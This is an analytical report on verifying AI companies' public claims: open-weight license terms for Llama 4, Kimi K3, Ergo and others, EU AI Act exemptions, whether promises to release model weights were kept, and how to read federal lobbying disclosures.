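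The Safety Advisory Group's record of its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex is the document most likely to change this verdict. OpenAI promises in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. If the record shows that the group approved a misalignment Safeguards Report before large-scale internal use began, the verdict becomes "kept". If it shows that the group considered the safeguards due and OpenAI went ahead without them, the verdict becomes "broken". If it shows that the group applied the autonomy condition before the dispute, with test scores to support its finding, "not triggered" becomes much easier to defend.

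## Checking the word "open" against the license text

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what one clause of OpenAI's framework required. Outsiders can also check claims about openness against specific clauses, and they usually get a firmer answer because a license sets out rights that other people may rely on in court. Developers use "open" for very different terms, so outsiders have to read the license itself. A company based in Paris can build a product on DeepSeek V4-Pro and sell it without asking anyone. Llama 4's weights are also free to download, but Meta gives the Paris company no right to use them.

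### What to read, and in what order

A checker should first copy the exact words of the announcement, which contains the claim, because "open source", "open-weight" and "open" mean different things. Second-hand accounts mix these terms up. For example, veda.ng, a personal site whose author compared the licenses of seven model families in August 2026, says in one place that Meta's Llama 4 announcement used "open source" and in another that Meta had moved to "open-weight" by then.

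Qualifying words need the same care. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on December 1 as "a fully open-weights model", but "fully" adds nothing, since people can either download the weights or not. The qualifiers in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) are more informative. Meta writes that the license has "limited commercial terms", which allow "many developers" to use the model for free, so presumably some developers can't.

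The next step is to read the license file. Many developers publish weights on Hugging Face, which keeps a history of every file and gives each saved change, called a commit, a permanent identifier. A link to the "main" version shows whatever text is there today, so the checker should save the link to the commit that was current on the date in question. The license tag at the top of a model's page is no substitute for the file, because the person who uploads the model chooses the tag. Amazon's tag for Ergo, "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license", does show that the terms are Amazon's own.

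Many licenses come with an acceptable use policy, a list of banned uses, and some make compliance a condition of the license. Llama 4's license does, and it gives the policy's web address without a version or date. Meta could therefore edit the policy without changing the license file, and only someone with a saved copy of the earlier policy could show what had changed.

The model page is the last document to check. It does not grant rights, but it can alert a reader to a term they missed. For example, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025), the model's page on Microsoft's Azure service, repeats an exclusion of European companies that is not in the license file. Anyone who uses a model through a cloud service also accepts that service's contract, which can forbid things the license allows.

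The checker asks the same five questions of each document:

1. Who may use the model?
2. For what purposes?
3. Up to what scale?
4. With what duty to display a name or credit the developer?
5. How can the rights end or change?

### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for software licenses. The fifth forbids discrimination against any person or group, and the sixth forbids restrictions on use in any field, such as business or genetic research. A license that breaks either rule is not open source under this definition, even if its other terms are permissive.

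The Open Source Initiative explained its objection to restrictions on use in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, written about Llama 2. Open source lets people use a technology as they choose without asking permission. The organization argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well, and that the lack of restrictions let the Linux kernel spread to medical devices, airplanes and rockets. It objects even to a clause telling users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and can be unjust. Someone who commits a crime with open-source software is still guilty of the crime, but the license adds no penalty of its own.

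The dispute over training data doesn't affect points 5 and 6, which concern who may use something and for what purpose. Those questions make as much sense for model weights as for code.

### Llama 4, clause by clause

| Question | Term for Llama 4 | Where it appears | Under the Open Source Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Nobody based in the European Union, for multimodal models | Use policy | Breaks point 5 |
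| For what? | Anything except the banned uses, which include fake reviews | Use policy | Breaks point 6 |
| What scale? | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | License, section 2 | Breaks point 5 |
| What naming? | Display "Built with Llama"; begin the names of derived models with "Llama"; include a copyright notice | License, section 1 | Not among the Open Source Initiative's stated objections |
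| How can it end? | Meta can terminate for any breach; suing over intellectual property in Llama ends it at once | License, sections 5 and 6 | Not among the stated objections |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company to get Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in March 2025, the calendar month before Llama 4's release. The count includes products that don't use Llama. Later growth or decline doesn't change the requirement, so a startup that reaches 700 million users in 2027 will not need permission. Meta can refuse at its sole discretion, and until it agrees, a company above the limit has none of the license's rights, even for research.

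veda.ng gets this clause wrong, describing it as a test of last month's users. The site also reports that the license bans using Llama's outputs to train a competing model. Llama 4's license has no such ban. It lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, provided that the name of any model they distribute begins with "Llama". Anyone who relied on the summary would have accused Meta of a restriction it does not impose and missed one that it does.

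The exclusion of Europeans is easy to miss because it appears only in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, not in the license file. The license file names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for licensees in the European Economic Area, so a reader who saw only that file would conclude that Europeans can use Llama 4. The policy withholds the basic rights from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion covers only multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but Scout and Maverick, the two models Meta released in April 2025, are both multimodal.

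The exclusion doesn't stop Europeans from using a finished product that somebody else has built on Llama 4. It probably doesn't apply to an American company's Berlin office either, because the company's principal place of business is elsewhere, though it probably would apply to a separate German subsidiary. Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

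Point 6 makes no exception for harmful uses, even ones few people would defend, such as the fake reviews that Meta's policy prohibits. The Open Source Initiative took better examples from the Llama 2 policy, which also restricted uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, two areas where a model could do a lot of good.

Meta's Llama license ends on the day a licensee files a lawsuit claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property, and the licensee must then delete the model. A newspaper that used Llama 4 could lose the model by suing Meta over its articles. Apache 2.0, a standard open source license, has a much narrower rule, under which a licensee who sues for patent infringement loses only the patent rights that the license granted.

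### Meta's case for the label

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a public letter in July 2024 that developers can adapt Llama to their own data, run it wherever they like and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its prices or terms. That October, after the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions did not fit the complexity of current models. Meta also defended its restrictions as a way to keep people safe.

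The practical argument is strong for most developers outside the EU, who get nearly everything an open source license would give them. The argument about definitions also has some merit, because even the critics of Meta's label don't agree on a standard. The Software Freedom Conservancy, another nonprofit, thought the new AI definition was too weak because it does not require developers to release the training data itself.

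But that disagreement does not affect whether Llama's license is open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative replied that the license can be judged without the AI definition. It said Llama 3 already failed points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, as well as the free software movement's "freedom 0", the freedom to use a program for any purpose. The organization had said earlier that it did not question Meta's wish to restrict competitors, only its use of "open source" for a license that does so.

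The safety argument can justify banning some uses, but it can't easily justify the 700-million-user limit, which depends on a company's size and not on what it does with the model. Meta could keep every restriction and drop the "open source" label, as it did in October 2026 when it described Muse Spark Open as "open-weight". By the definitions used here, Llama 4 has open weights but is not open source.

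### Current licenses compared

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made its license more restrictive between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025), for Kimi K2, added one condition to the standard MIT license. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the Kimi K3 license, published in July 2026, is no longer called "modified MIT" and that some hosting companies now need a separate agreement. Willison also credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" and not "open source".

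Amazon imposes a similar condition on companies that host Ergo for others, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German analysis of the license. OpenAI chose simpler terms for its gpt-oss models, which GeekWire reports are available under Apache 2.0. Three weeks before the planned release of Mistral Large 4, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral would use a custom license.

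| Model | License | Limit by size | Banned uses | Name or credit | Terms according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | 700 million monthly users in March 2025 | Yes | Display and naming duties | Meta |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosting businesses with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Unconfirmed | Large products must display "Kimi K3" | Moonshot AI |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon's own | Hosting businesses with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Yes | No duty to credit Amazon; copies must include the license | KIberblick |
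| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own, as announced | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Franzen |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | Apache 2.0 | None | Separate usage policy | Keep notices | GeekWire, veda.ng |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | Separate use policy | Keep notices | veda.ng |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Apache 2.0 | None | None | Keep notices | veda.ng |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash | MIT | None | None | Keep notices | veda.ng |

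Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard texts, so for the last four rows we only need to confirm that the license belongs to the model in question. This check is worth doing given veda.ng's mistakes about Llama, and it has to be done for each model because developers change licenses within a family. Google released the first two generations of Gemma under its own terms, and Alibaba used a custom license for early Qwen models, as DeepSeek did for V3. Alibaba still does not release the weights of its Qwen-Max models.

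Moonshot tightened its license terms between K2 and K3 and may have changed them again since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscores K3's other open-weight rivals on several of Amazon's tests, therefore needs its own check. So does DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had been released by October.

Kimi K3's license sets two revenue thresholds of $20 million. A licensee must display the model's name if one product's revenue passes $20 million in a month. If any part of its corporate group runs a hosting business, it must also sign an agreement once the whole group's revenue passes $20 million over any 12 months. A group could pass the second threshold while earning less than a tenth as much per month as the first requires.

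Amazon's limit also counts the revenue of a company's whole group, not just its revenue from Ergo. A large company that sells access to the model as a sideline would therefore quickly need a contract, while one that uses Ergo for a support chat in its own software would not. The license bans deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. KIberblick found that versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face a day after the release, and anyone who uses one breaks the license. Ergo's terms are generous to most users, but the hosting limit conflicts with point 5 and the banned uses conflict with point 6.

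The gpt-oss and Gemma models are harder to classify because their developers combine an open source license with a separate policy. Apache 2.0 bans no uses, so the checker has to establish whether the developer made the policy a condition of using the weights or only published it alongside them. veda.ng describes OpenAI's policy as a list of prohibited uses, but the short policy that OpenAI released with the models in August 2025 only has users agree to comply with applicable law. That clause would hardly affect most people, but the Open Source Initiative objected to a similar one in Llama 2.

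Mistral's announcement does not make clear what people can do with Large 4. It calls the model "fully open-weight", but the page's web address contains "oss", the usual abbreviation for open-source software. A web address is too weak a basis for accusing a company of a false claim. Stanciuc (2026) confirms in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the weights are on Hugging Face. Mistral released Large 4's predecessor, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, so a custom license would be a step away from open source even if Mistral has described the new model accurately.

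### Why the label has legal weight in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has fewer duties if the model is free and open source. A model qualifies under Article 53 only if its license lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. Calling the model open in an announcement is not enough. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

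| Duty | Open source model without systemic risk | Open source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
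| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a license does not qualify for the exemption if it limits the model to research or noncommercial use, forbids redistribution, sets restrictions based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. The Commission allows, however, narrow and proportionate bans on uses that pose serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. This makes its test looser than point 6 of the Open Source Definition, so a license could fail the definition but still qualify for the exemption.

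Llama 4's license fails the Commission's test on its user limit alone. The licenses for Kimi K3 and Ergo probably fail too, since both require some hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. Models under plain Apache 2.0 or MIT terms meet the license condition, and adding a narrow safety policy would not necessarily change that.

For the largest models, the license may make no difference. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations per second, which is about 40% of its peak at a standard precision, the total would be:

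4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

That is twice the Act's threshold, so training would have stayed below it only if the chips ran at less than half that speed. Mistral Large 4 is therefore probably presumed to pose systemic risk, in which case even an Apache license would not exempt Mistral from the documentation duties. The exemption mainly helps developers of smaller models.

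A different exemption, in Article 2(12), covers AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. Open-source systems are exempt from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators. A company that uses an Apache-licensed model to build a tool for screening job applicants is not exempt, because the Act treats that use as high-risk.

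Developers have until August 2, 2027 to meet these duties for models they released before the duties began, including Llama 4. If Meta has not prepared the documentation that an open source license would have exempted it from, the right verdict before then is "not triggered".

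## Checking what came with the weights and whether promises of openness lasted

DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro under the MIT license, so anyone may change the model and sell the result. But the license covers only the files DeepSeek publishes and doesn't require it to release its training data or training code. Without those, nobody outside the company can rebuild the model or find out what went into it. A checker therefore also has to list what was released with the weights.

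### The parts of a release

In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab in Seattle, released Olmo 3, one of the most complete model releases. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, consists mostly of weights.

| Part | What a user can do with it | Olmo 3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model privately, fine-tune it, study its internals | Yes | Yes |
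| Inference code | Run the model as the developer intended | Yes | Yes, through standard software |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model; with the data and enough computing power, train it again with changes | Yes | None announced |
| Training data, or a description of it | With the data: search it for test questions, private details or copyrighted text. With a description: judge the sources and build something similar | The data itself | None announced |
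| Evaluation code | Repeat the developer's tests with the same settings | Yes | A report on methods |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when an ability or flaw appeared; restart training partway through | Yes, from each main stage | None announced |

The last column is based on what Meta wrote when it released the model. Before recording a part as missing, a checker should also look in the model card and the code repository.

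Tools for changing a finished model are different from the code used to train it, though the two are easy to confuse. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which lets developers adapt Muse Spark Open to their own purposes but doesn't show them how Meta made the model.

The missing data matters most to anyone who wants to check Meta's claims. A model's score on a benchmark means little if the benchmark's questions were in its training data. Anyone can search for those questions in Olmo 3's training corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Outsiders who have only Muse Spark Open's weights can look for signs that it memorized the answers, but they can't determine for certain whether it was trained on the questions.

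### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Besides granting the usual open source freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, the developer must supply three things that make those freedoms usable:

1. *Data information.* This is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It includes a complete description of all the data, covering where it came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee.
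2. *Code.* The developer must publish the complete source code for training and running the system, including any code it used to filter data or test the model.
3. *Parameters.* These are the weights. Intermediate checkpoints appear only as an example of what a developer might include.

The weights, data information and code must all come under open source terms. The definition applies the same rule to parts of a system, so a developer who claims "open source weights" must also release the data information and code used to produce them. Releasing only the weights under an Apache or MIT license doesn't meet the definition.

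Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy consider the first requirement too lax, because developers can withhold the data itself. Outsiders can't check a description against data they have never seen. Lists of web pages also become outdated as the pages change or disappear.

The case for the compromise is partly legal. All Things Open, which runs open source conferences, argues that detailed information makes a system reproducible without breaking the laws that restrict data sharing. A hospital could then release an open source model trained on patient records that it isn't allowed to publish. The Open Source Initiative adds in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that even a system's creators struggle to replicate its training reliably, so having the data would not guarantee an identical model. These are good reasons to excuse a developer who can't share data, but much weaker reasons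 to excuse one who could share it and chooses not to.

Meta thought the draft definition was too strict, according to The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*. The company objected to a yes-or-no test. Given the cost and complexity of large models, it wanted a spectrum of openness that let developers decide what to release. It also said that few models met the definition and that none of those was state of the art.

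Meta was probably right about the models. Those that passed the organization's own trials were Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, all well behind the leading models by then. Even now, the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Publishing training data helps rivals build similar models and gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, which helps explain why the biggest companies don't do it.

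Openness is a spectrum, but "open source" can still name one end of it. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute, praised Meta's Llama models as a step in the right direction and added, "But they are just not open source." Farhadi's institute gains from a strict definition, as Meta gains from a loose one. A checker doesn't have to choose between the two definitions and can compare a record of which parts a developer released, and under what terms, with either one.

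### License tags on Hugging Face

Many models that use the word "open" don't come with a clear license. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, presented a study done as a master's student at Duke University with the Open Source Initiative as mentor. Toscano searched Hugging Face for models with "open" in their name or description, found 20,069, and collected the license tag, author and dates for each.

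The license was unknown for 58% of the models. Another 28% were under Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the count of 5,783 models is closer to 29%. Most were adaptations of existing models, and Alibaba's Qwen family was the most common base.

Toscano concedes that the search results were noisy, since a search for "open" can return models whose developers don't claim to be open. The sample also covered about 2% of Hugging Face's models at most, rather than the roughly 10% Toscano estimates, because the platform passed a million models in September 2024.

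A more serious mistake is to take "unknown" to mean "no license", as Toscano does. The study relied on tags, and a model can have a license without a tag. For example, xAI left the tag empty on Grok 2's Hugging Face page, so the study counted the license as unknown, but the page's text identifies it as the Grok 2 Community License Agreement. The 58% is therefore the share of models without a usable tag, and the share without any license must be lower. When a model has no license, copyright law normally reserves the rights to the author, and a careful company won't build on it.

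The results were very different in a second sample of 2,028 models from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI. In that sample, 61% of models were under Apache 2.0 or MIT, and only 8% had an unknown license, so most of the missing tags in the main sample probably come from individuals and small groups. None of Meta's 70 models was under Apache 2.0 or MIT. The large developers also tended to use custom licenses for their flagships and standard ones for smaller or older models, so counting all their models makes them look more permissive than counting only their best ones would.

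Neither sample shows how many developers published data or training code. An Apache tag covers whatever is in the repository, which is often only the weights.

### Promises with a deadline

Companies also promise to open models later. These promises are often easy to check, because the weights are either available for download or not.

| Promise | Deadline | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
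| xAI, March 11, 2024: open-source Grok | That week | Grok-1, March 17 | Kept |
| Alibaba, February 2025: release Qwen2.5-Max under Apache 2.0 | "Soon" | No weights | Broken, if a plan counts as a promise |
| OpenAI, March 31, 2025: release an open-weight reasoning model | "In the coming months" | gpt-oss, August 5 | Kept |
| xAI, August 6, 2025: open-source Grok 2 | The following week | Weights on August 23 | Broken, by about a week |
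| xAI, August 23, 2025: open-source Grok 3 | "In about 6 months" | No sign of a release | Probably broken |
| Meta, August 10, 2026: open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | "In the coming weeks" | Muse Spark Open, October 15 | Kept |

xAI started well. As The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok* reported, developers got the weights and architecture of its first model within a week of the promise by Elon Musk, the company's founder. The next release came late and was less open than Musk said. He declared Grok 2.5, xAI's best model of 2024, "now open source", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. xAI had published the weights under a restrictive license of its own. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists no training code and no information about the training data.

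In the same post, Musk promised to open Grok 3, which made it due around late February 2026. Earlier that month, someone asked him on X whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes". He was only repeating his pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) calls the answer its fulfillment. The evidence that xAI then missed the date is thin. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an undated summary of a Reddit discussion, describes the model as still unreleased a year after the promise. A checker can get better evidence by looking at xAI's Hugging Face and GitHub accounts and saving a dated capture of each.

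xAI has opened other things since. It published X's recommendation algorithm in January 2026, and in July it released the code of Grok Build, its coding tool, under Apache 2.0. The second release came a day after users found that the tool could upload whole directories from their computers, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounts. Neither release counts toward the promise, which was about a model.

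Alibaba described its intention as a plan, which is weaker than a commitment, and "soon" sets no deadline. Still, readers in February 2025 would not have expected to be waiting 21 months later. Alibaba did not abandon open weights, since it released Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in April 2025, but it has kept its Max flagships closed.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models 127 days after Sam Altman promised an open-weight model in "the coming months". He postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests, but four months is a fair reading of that phrase. OpenAI didn't release the training data or training code, but Altman had promised only an open-weight model. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. That gap didn't break a promise either, because OpenAI had warned in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns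 to reduce what it published.

A company may be right to break a promise of openness. Time reports that many people in AI safety fear open models could cause worse harms than the deepfakes those models have already enabled. If xAI held Grok 3 back for such a reason, it could say so and withdraw the promise. Musk's "Yes" suggests he had no such reason in mind in February.

### Meta's change of strategy

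Meta is a harder case because it never promised to open every model. In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that open source "will make the world more prosperous and safer". This argument for open source doesn't commit Meta to publishing any particular model. Three months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built, and that the company would hold back a model if its abilities made release irresponsible.

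He repeated the reservation a year later in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), writing that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position had not changed and that it planned to keep releasing leading open source models while training some closed ones.

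Nolan's reading proved right for the next year. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary when it launched the model in April 2026, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models. In August he wrote, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. By writing "resume", he acknowledged that Meta had stopped. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, sixteen months after Llama 4.

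All this is best recorded as a change of strategy that Meta had earlier reserved the right to make. The closest thing to a broken promise is the spokesperson's statement that Meta planned to "continue", which gave no date or number of models.

The reservation doesn't answer every criticism, though. In 2024, Zuckerberg made an exception for models with dangerous abilities. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta now keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for reasons of security and performance, and performance was not part of that exception. Only his broader remark that he had not committed to releasing everything covers performance, and that remark would excuse any decision. He also argued in 2024 that open models free developers from suppliers who might change their terms. Developers can keep the Llama weights they already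 have, but those who counted on a successor still depended on Meta.

Meta's promise of August 2026 was much more specific. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights only five days earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported the promise as "a way for developers to access" the model, which Meta could have provided through a paid service. Meta had actually promised to open the weights in "the coming weeks". It did so 66 days later, which stretches that phrase, but it had set no date.

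Meta had also promised only "a version" of the model. Muse Spark Open went through additional safety training, so test results for the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 don't automatically apply to it. Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but put the larger model under its own license with commercial limits. The promise was about weights, so that license doesn't break it.

Two of Meta's other promises remain to be checked. On the day of the release, Meta said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". In August, Zuckerberg had said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta reported in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its framework, but did not mention the board. A published board decision dated before October 15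 would show that this arrangement was already working when Meta released its largest open model.

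## Reading federal lobbying reports

AI companies also tell the public what regulation they want, and LD-2 reports are the main federal record of their lobbying on it. These reports show which issues a company raised, but not what it asked for. A report can therefore contradict a company's claim that it didn't lobby on a subject, but it can't confirm that the company supported a bill, because the bill would be listed whether the company lobbied for or against it.

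### Who has to register

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who works for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for a client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Research and planning for contacts count toward the 20%. A company that employs such a person must register within 45 days if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These dollar thresholds have applied since January 2025, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate issue jointly.

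Only contact with a "covered official" can count as a lobbying contact. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company can discuss testing standards with a government scientist without making a lobbying contact.

A person counts as a lobbyist only if they meet both the contact test and the time test. In an example from the guidance, one lawyer at a firm contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

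Chief executives rarely spend 20% of their working time on lobbying, so companies rarely have to list them as lobbyists. A registered company must still count the cost of an executive's trip to Washington and a share of the executive's salary in the lobbying total it reports. Sam Altman or Dario Amodei could meet a dozen senators in a quarter without either name appearing in an LD-2 report.

### What a report contains

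| Part of the report | What the filer enters | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | Who lobbied, and for whom | Anthropic is both when its own staff lobby |
| Money | A company's expenses, or a firm's income from the client | $1,970,000 for April to June 2026 |
| Accounting method | A, B or C | A, in the first quarter of 2026 |
| General issue code | A subject from a fixed list, with a separate page for each | CPI, for the computer industry |
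| Specific issues | A description in the filer's own words, with any bill numbers | "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence, Reliability, Cybersecurity, Infrastructure and National Security" |
| Institutions contacted | The House, the Senate and any federal agencies | Both houses, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments |
| Lobbyists | In-house lobbyists who worked on the issue | Four, in the third quarter of 2025 |

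The report doesn't list the number of meetings, their dates, or the officials who attended. Each issue code has its own page, so a reader can connect an agency with a code, but not with a specific sentence when the page has several.

Companies must also disclose any government jobs their lobbyists held in the past 20 years. According to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, one of Anthropic's lobbyists was chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and another was a lawyer for the Senate Judiciary Committee. A filer has to give these jobs only once for each client, when it first lists the lobbyist, so they may appear only in an earlier report. An empty field in a later report doesn't mean the lobbyist never worked in government.

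LD-2 reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. Anthropic filed its first two reports of 2026 on April 20 and July 20, the last days allowed. Companies have until January 20, 2027 to report what they have lobbied on since October 1, so nobody can yet compare their recent statements about federal bills with those reports.

The description of specific issues is the most useful part for checking a company's claims. Under the guidance, filers should give the number of any bill they lobbied on and enough detail for the public to understand the issue without looking elsewhere. Anthropic's entry about "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence" falls short of that, because it shows only that the company lobbied on AI and security.

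Other entries are more informative. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the same quarter, Anthropic listed export controls, AI safety standards, Defense Department procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Meta's subjects included online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.

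The subjects a company lobbies on often reflect its immediate problems. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbying focused on defense procurement, "supply chain risk" and acceptable use policy. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic spent $1.6M on lobbying in Q1 2026, outpacing OpenAI’s $1M* (2026) notes that the company was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. A reader who knows about the dispute can guess what Anthropic wanted, but the evidence for that guess comes from the lawsuit, not from the lobbying report.

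### Why a report doesn't show which side a company took

The statute requires a list of the "specific issues" a filer lobbied on, including bill numbers. Neither the statute nor the guidance requires the filer to say whether it supported a bill, opposed it or wanted it amended. The guidance's model entry for a client interested in military spending on environmental cleanup names the bill, the title and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". The same entry could be filed whether the client wanted the money doubled or cut.

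There are two partial exceptions. If a foreign entity has an interest in the issue and either owns at least 20% of the client or largely controls its lobbying, filers must describe that interest. The guidance suggests naming the outcome that would benefit the entity. Some filers also reveal their aim in how they describe an issue, for example by writing "temporary tariff suspension" instead of "tariffs". A checker can quote such wording as evidence of the company's position.

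Even a clearly named subject in a lobbying report can cover two different aims. Anthropic has long argued for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and in the third quarter of 2025 it lobbied on the AI Diffusion Rule, which concerned such exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the company had to take models offline. When Anthropic listed "export controls" for the second quarter of 2026, it may have been asking for tighter rules on chips, looser rules on its own models, or both. The entry therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic was lobbying against controls it supports in public.

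The amounts don't show a company's position on regulation either. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarizing the Financial Times, describes the companies' record spending as partly an attempt to limit regulation. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, quotes an advocate who went further, saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the same article notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, and Anthropic has put tens of millions of dollars behind candidates and groups that want it.

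### Adding up the money

A company's own report includes what it pays outside lobbying firms. The firms also report that money as income, so anyone who adds the two counts it twice. For example, if a company spends $800,000 on its own staff and $200,000 on a firm, it reports $1 million and the firm reports $200,000. Adding the two reports gives $1.2 million, but the company spent $1 million.

Legis1 makes this mistake in a profile of Anthropic. It adds $3.92 million of "in-house" lobbying to $1.02 million paid to outside firms and gets $4.94 million. The right figure is between $3.92 million and $4.94 million. The profile starts in March 2023, a year before Anthropic's in-house lobbying began. The firms' fees from that year belong in the total because Anthropic had not reported them itself.

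POGO's figures may have the same problem. POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. But the companies' own reports for the second quarter add up to less than $5.2 million. Anthropic reported $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. POGO may have included outside firms, or the companies may have amended their reports. If POGO counted the same way each quarter, its growth rate is more reliable than its total.

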